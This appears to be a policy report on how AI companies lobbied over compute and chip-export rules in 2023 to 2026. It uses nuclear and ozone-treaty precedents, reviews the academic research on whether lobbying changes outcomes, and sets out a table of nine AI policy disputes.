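The case for optimism is that positions moved quickly in 2026. Ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the July breach, its competitors had signed a pact with the president, and by December its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was saying "We must establish a stopping point." A worse accident, with deaths or a long power cut, could presumably move Congress too. But the government first intervened in June, before the breach, and the pact that followed was voluntary, so the breach changed companies' statements much more than their legal obligations.

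After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no new operating licences for almost a year. It could stop immediately because the law had required reactor operators to hold licences since 1954. Slower growth in electricity demand and rising construction costs also contributed to the industry's decline, so the usual account of nuclear power as a technology stopped by an accident overstates the accident's role. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered in the four years before the accident.

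The ozone treaty is a closer precedent for the labs' proposals. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required deep cuts in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. The US Senate approved it 83 to 0. DuPont, the largest producer, had fought regulation for years but backed international limits in 1986, when it expected to sell substitutes and wanted foreign competitors to face the same rules.

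Like CFCs, frontier AI has few producers, some of which now want common limits. The Montreal Protocol also made its members restrict trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join, and the United States and its allies could restrict chip sales in a similar way. But CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue and, unlike DuPont, OpenAI and Anthropic have no substitute to sell, although they could still earn money from existing models under a limit on new ones.

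Both responses also relied on preparation. Regulators already licensed reactors in 1979, and governments had signed a framework agreement on ozone two months before the scientists published their discovery. Preparation for an AI disaster is uneven. Officials could use the June order's classified test to identify dangerous models, and NYU Stern considers it a sturdier basis for oversight than Biden's order. If a disaster happened in 2027, the Commerce Department could probably use export controls against a particular model within days, as it did with Fable 5. But no agency could order the labs to stop training, and American officials would have to negotiate with China without an agreed way to count its chips.

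## How much of the outcome does lobbying explain?

Lobbying probably explains the timing and details of compute rules better than it explains whether governments adopt them. In the United States, the president's position has usually mattered more than any company's spending. Companies may have helped form that position, but it is hard to say how much.

### Why influence is hard to measure

A company's influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without its lobbying, and nobody can observe the latter. Firms also choose which rules to lobby on. They look more powerful than they are if they lobby mainly where they expect to win, but they can look weaker than they are if they spend most when a rule threatens their main business, because heavy spending then tends to coincide with defeats.

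Officials may already agree with a company before it lobbies them. David Sacks might have defended chip sales to China even if Jensen Huang had never spoken to him. Private conversations leave little record, and the most successful lobbying may stop anyone from introducing a bill.

Even a bill's clear defeat can overstate the influence of the lobbyists who opposed it, since most attempts to change policy fail. In the largest study of American lobbying, policy had not changed after two years on 68 of 98 issues. If a company fights ten new rules and eight fail, it might deserve credit for only one, because about seven would have failed anyway at the study's rate. This comparison is rough because lobbyists were active on all 98 issues, so the study's rate already reflects lobbying.

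### What would count as evidence

A meeting followed by a favourable decision is weak evidence that lobbying influenced the decision. The evidence is stronger if the official had earlier taken the opposite view and nothing else had changed in the meantime. A written request that later appears in the law is even stronger evidence, provided officials weren't already planning the change.

There is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic's July 2024 letter influenced California's SB 1047, because it came before the amendments and Scott Wiener credited the company with several of them. The evidence that Huang's meetings with Trump influenced policy is much weaker, because trade talks with China were going on at the same time and could also have affected the outcome.

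Researchers can estimate the effect of lobbying better when they have many similar cases. In *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* (2006), John de Figueiredo and Brian Silverman studied American universities that lobbied Congress for grants. Universities with a local member on an appropriations committee got back roughly $11 to $36 for each dollar they spent on lobbying. For the others, the return was close to zero. Much of *Advancing the Empirical Research on Lobbying* (2014), a review by de Figueiredo and Brian Richter, covers ways to separate the effects of lobbying from the reasons firms lobby. Chip policy offers few chances to do this, because researchers have only one Nvidia and one president to study.

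### Does the richer side win?

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, studied a random sample of 98 lobbying issues from 1999 to 2002, whereas studies of lobbying often start from famous scandals, which are not typical. They picked organisations from federal lobbying reports, with the busiest most likely to be chosen, and asked a lobbyist at each one which issue they had worked on most recently. The issues ranged from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for four years.

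The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52 per cent of the 64 issues where the researchers could compare spending, which is close to chance. The side that gave more in campaign contributions succeeded 47 per cent of the time. In their summary of the book, Baumgartner and colleagues say that resources explain less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure.

This doesn't mean that money is useless. Rich companies often faced rich opponents, and only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance. When the researchers measured each side's resources against its opponents', money did help:

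| Side | Change in its situation | Estimated chance of success after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Defends existing policy | From relatively poor to relatively rich | Rises from 76% to 94% |
| Wants a new policy | From relatively poor to relatively rich | Rises from 17% to 32% |
| Defends existing policy | The administration starts pushing for change | Falls from 88% to 29% |
| Wants a new policy | The administration starts defending existing policy | Falls from 24% to 6% |

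"Relatively poor" and "relatively rich" here mean the 20th and 80th percentiles. Over four years, the advantage of money shrank for defenders of existing policy and disappeared for those who wanted change.

The study is a limited guide to compute rules because its sample leans towards issues that involved Congress, whereas BIS writes many chip rules without Congress. It also measures attempts to change policy, so it may miss what powerful companies won years earlier and still keep under existing policy.

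Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), reached a conclusion that sounds very different. They found that average citizens' views made almost no difference to policy once they accounted for the views of the affluent and the positions of interest groups. They took 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether each change happened within four years. They compared the outcomes with the views of people on middle incomes, the views of people at the 90th income percentile, and the positions of about 40 powerful interest groups and industries. With all three in one statistical model, the coefficient was 0.03 for average citizens, 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups.

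The main criticism concerns the first two numbers. Middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their effects in a model. *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (Bashir, 2015) simulated cases in which average citizens had real influence, with a true coefficient of about 0.4. The method still estimated their influence as essentially zero more than a fifth of the time. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the questions, and the affluent got their way on 53 per cent of those.

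These criticisms weaken the result for interest groups less, which is the result relevant to lobbying, but it has other problems. Gilens and Page chose most of the groups by their reputation for power, which groups earn partly by winning. The model also includes what the groups wanted but not what they did about it, so it can't distinguish the effect of lobbying from cases where policymakers already agreed with the groups. And Bashir notes that the whole model explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

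Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) examines whether the two studies contradict each other. They don't necessarily, because business as a whole may benefit from American policy even though the richer side in a particular dispute wins only half the time, especially when both sides are businesses. The fight over the GAIN AI Act, between Nvidia and its cloud customers, had businesses on both sides.

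Lobbying can be worth paying for even when it has little effect on the outcome. Karam Kang studied every federal energy bill of 2007 and 2008 in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) and found that lobbying had only a very small effect on whether a bill passed. Companies still earned an average return of more than 130 per cent because so much money was at stake. Nvidia also had enough at stake in 2025 for lobbying to make sense, even if the effect was small.

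### Studies of AI companies

Research on AI lobbying is newer and covers companies' methods more than their results. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews early that year with AI policy experts, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials discuss. They named direct advocacy in 13 and influence through academics in ten. Only four experts considered donations and gifts important at the time. These figures count mentions, so they don't show which method works best.

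Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, that is, bent it to serve private interests at the public's expense. They worried more about weak rules than about strict ones designed to shut out competitors. One economist said the worry that regulation will keep out newcomers "just simply doesn't apply" to training runs that cost a billion dollars.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) read 100 news articles and found 249 instances of methods they associate with capture. The companies' most common justifications included claims that regulation stifles innovation and that the national interest requires lighter rules. The researchers say their study does not measure how much capture occurs. News articles also over-represent conflict, a bias that random sampling avoids.

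Public comments show more directly what companies tell officials. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Allowing for comment length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual companies, which suggests that companies leave much of the legal argument to their trade associations.

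If companies win through better information, they evidently don't do it through the sources they cite in their comments. The comments may not change the rules much either. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules, which found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it did not change the binding text in response.

### Comparing the episodes

The table covers nine disputes over AI rules and gives the explanation that fits each best, together with the main reason to doubt it.

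| Episode | What companies wanted | What happened | Best explanation | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rule, October 2023 | Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm: no new limits | BIS tightened the limits | Technical merit, since redesigned chips had got round the old rule | Both parties favoured a hard line on China |
| SB 1047 amendments, August 2024 | Anthropic: no new agency, fewer penalties before harm | Wiener agreed to much of this | Lobbying | Other critics were pressing him too |
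| Federal reporting duty, January 2025 | NetChoice: no Biden order | Trump revoked the order | Party politics | Some AI investors had backed Trump |
| AI Diffusion Rule, May 2025 | Nvidia, Oracle: scrap it. Anthropic: keep it | BIS stopped enforcing it | The president's trade aims | Companies and allied governments had lobbied for this |
| Ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft: pass it | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 | Party politics, since Republican governors objected | The ban was unusually broad |
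| H20 licences, summer 2025 | Nvidia: permission to sell | Washington granted licences | Lobbying or Chinese pressure | The two overlapped in time |
| Affiliates Rule, November 2025 | Applied Materials stood to regain $600 million | Washington suspended the rule | Chinese pressure | Private lobbying may have helped |
| GAIN AI Act, December 2025 | Nvidia: drop it. Microsoft, Amazon: keep it | Negotiators dropped it | The president's trade aims | Nvidia may have influenced those aims |
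| Chip Security Act, March 2026 | SIA: more study before any mandate | Committee approved it with longer deadlines | Technical merit | The sponsor credited "industry feedback" |

The rows cover disputes that attracted attention, not a random sample, so counting them would prove little. Lobbying is easiest to identify where it changed the details of a bill. It is harder to identify where the question was whether a rule should exist at all, because a president, a foreign government or a party usually wanted the same outcome as the companies that won.

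The hardest problem is judging how far Trump's aims were his own. PBS News' *Why Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back on top* (2026) notes that he has staked the country's economic growth on AI, which gives him a reason to help Nvidia whether or not it lobbies him.

In November 2026 Trump put pressure on Nvidia, whose board had ruled out bringing Huang back as chief executive. He argued publicly for Huang's return on 20 November and sent members of his administration to persuade the directors over the weekend, and by Monday they had reversed course, according to The Straits Times' *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO* (2026). He has treated other chipmakers similarly, calling for Intel's chief executive to resign before negotiating a 10 per cent government stake in the company.

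Trump chose Huang, so he was not simply doing what Nvidia's lobbyists asked. Still, Huang had spent almost two years cultivating him, which may be partly why Trump valued Nvidia so highly. The evidence suggests that Trump already wanted to make deals over chips, and that Huang probably affected when he acted and on what terms.

### Why did chip limits do better in 2026?

The GAIN AI Act and the bills of 2026 are useful to compare because they had much in common. Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren led the Senate effort both times, Nvidia opposed both efforts, and both depended on the final negotiations over the defence bill.

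Nvidia disclosed $650,000 less in lobbying spending in the second quarter of 2026 than in the third quarter of 2025, but that difference is too small to explain much. The White House's behaviour changed more, from telling Congress to reject the bill in 2025 to negotiating over the text in 2026. In the study by Baumgartner and colleagues, supporters of a new policy were about four times as likely to succeed when the administration was not defending the existing one.

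That doesn't prove the White House made the difference. Nvidia also had less revenue in China to protect by late 2026, and the scandal over Huang made chip limits harder to oppose. A House committee overwhelmingly supported the 2026 bills too, whereas the House defence bill of 2025 contained nothing like the GAIN AI Act.

Persistence helped too. When the GAIN AI Act failed, lawmakers were already working on the SAFE Act, which would have written existing limits on chip sales to China into law, according to Transport Topics. Such persistence is normal in Washington. Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues, and on 62 of them lobbying began before the two-year Congress in which they first studied the issue and continued after it. On ten issues, there was no change after two years but a major change after four. Nvidia's victory in December 2025 may therefore have gained it a year, but it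 could not use most of that time because Beijing held up the H200s.

### Delay and division

Companies have done better at delaying mandates than at preventing them, as with the longer deadlines in the Chip Security Act. Delay is easier because opponents only have to keep existing policy in place for longer. They can also ask for more technical study, and a former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where they know far more than officials do.

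A delay can be justified, and the one for chip tracking probably was. The useful test is whether a company accepts the rule once officials have dealt with its stated objection. The SIA was still objecting to the tracking mandates in March 2026, the month the committee approved the longer deadline.

Companies have lobbied less successfully when they disagree with one another. Another expert told Wei and colleagues that "industry consensus" was by far the biggest channel of influence, because governments often defer to it. A trade association can less easily claim consensus when a prominent company takes the other side, as Anthropic did when it endorsed California's SB 53 and when it left ITI over the chip bills.

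Politicians sometimes affect the outcome more than divisions within the industry do. Nvidia defeated the GAIN AI Act, even though Microsoft and Amazon supported the bill, because the White House sided with Nvidia. Republican governors probably did more than Anthropic's opposition to defeat the ban on state AI laws.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from division among companies, because they tend to split over rules that give some of them an advantage or place little burden on them. SB 53 required less of developers than SB 1047, so it would have been easier to pass even if Anthropic had said nothing.
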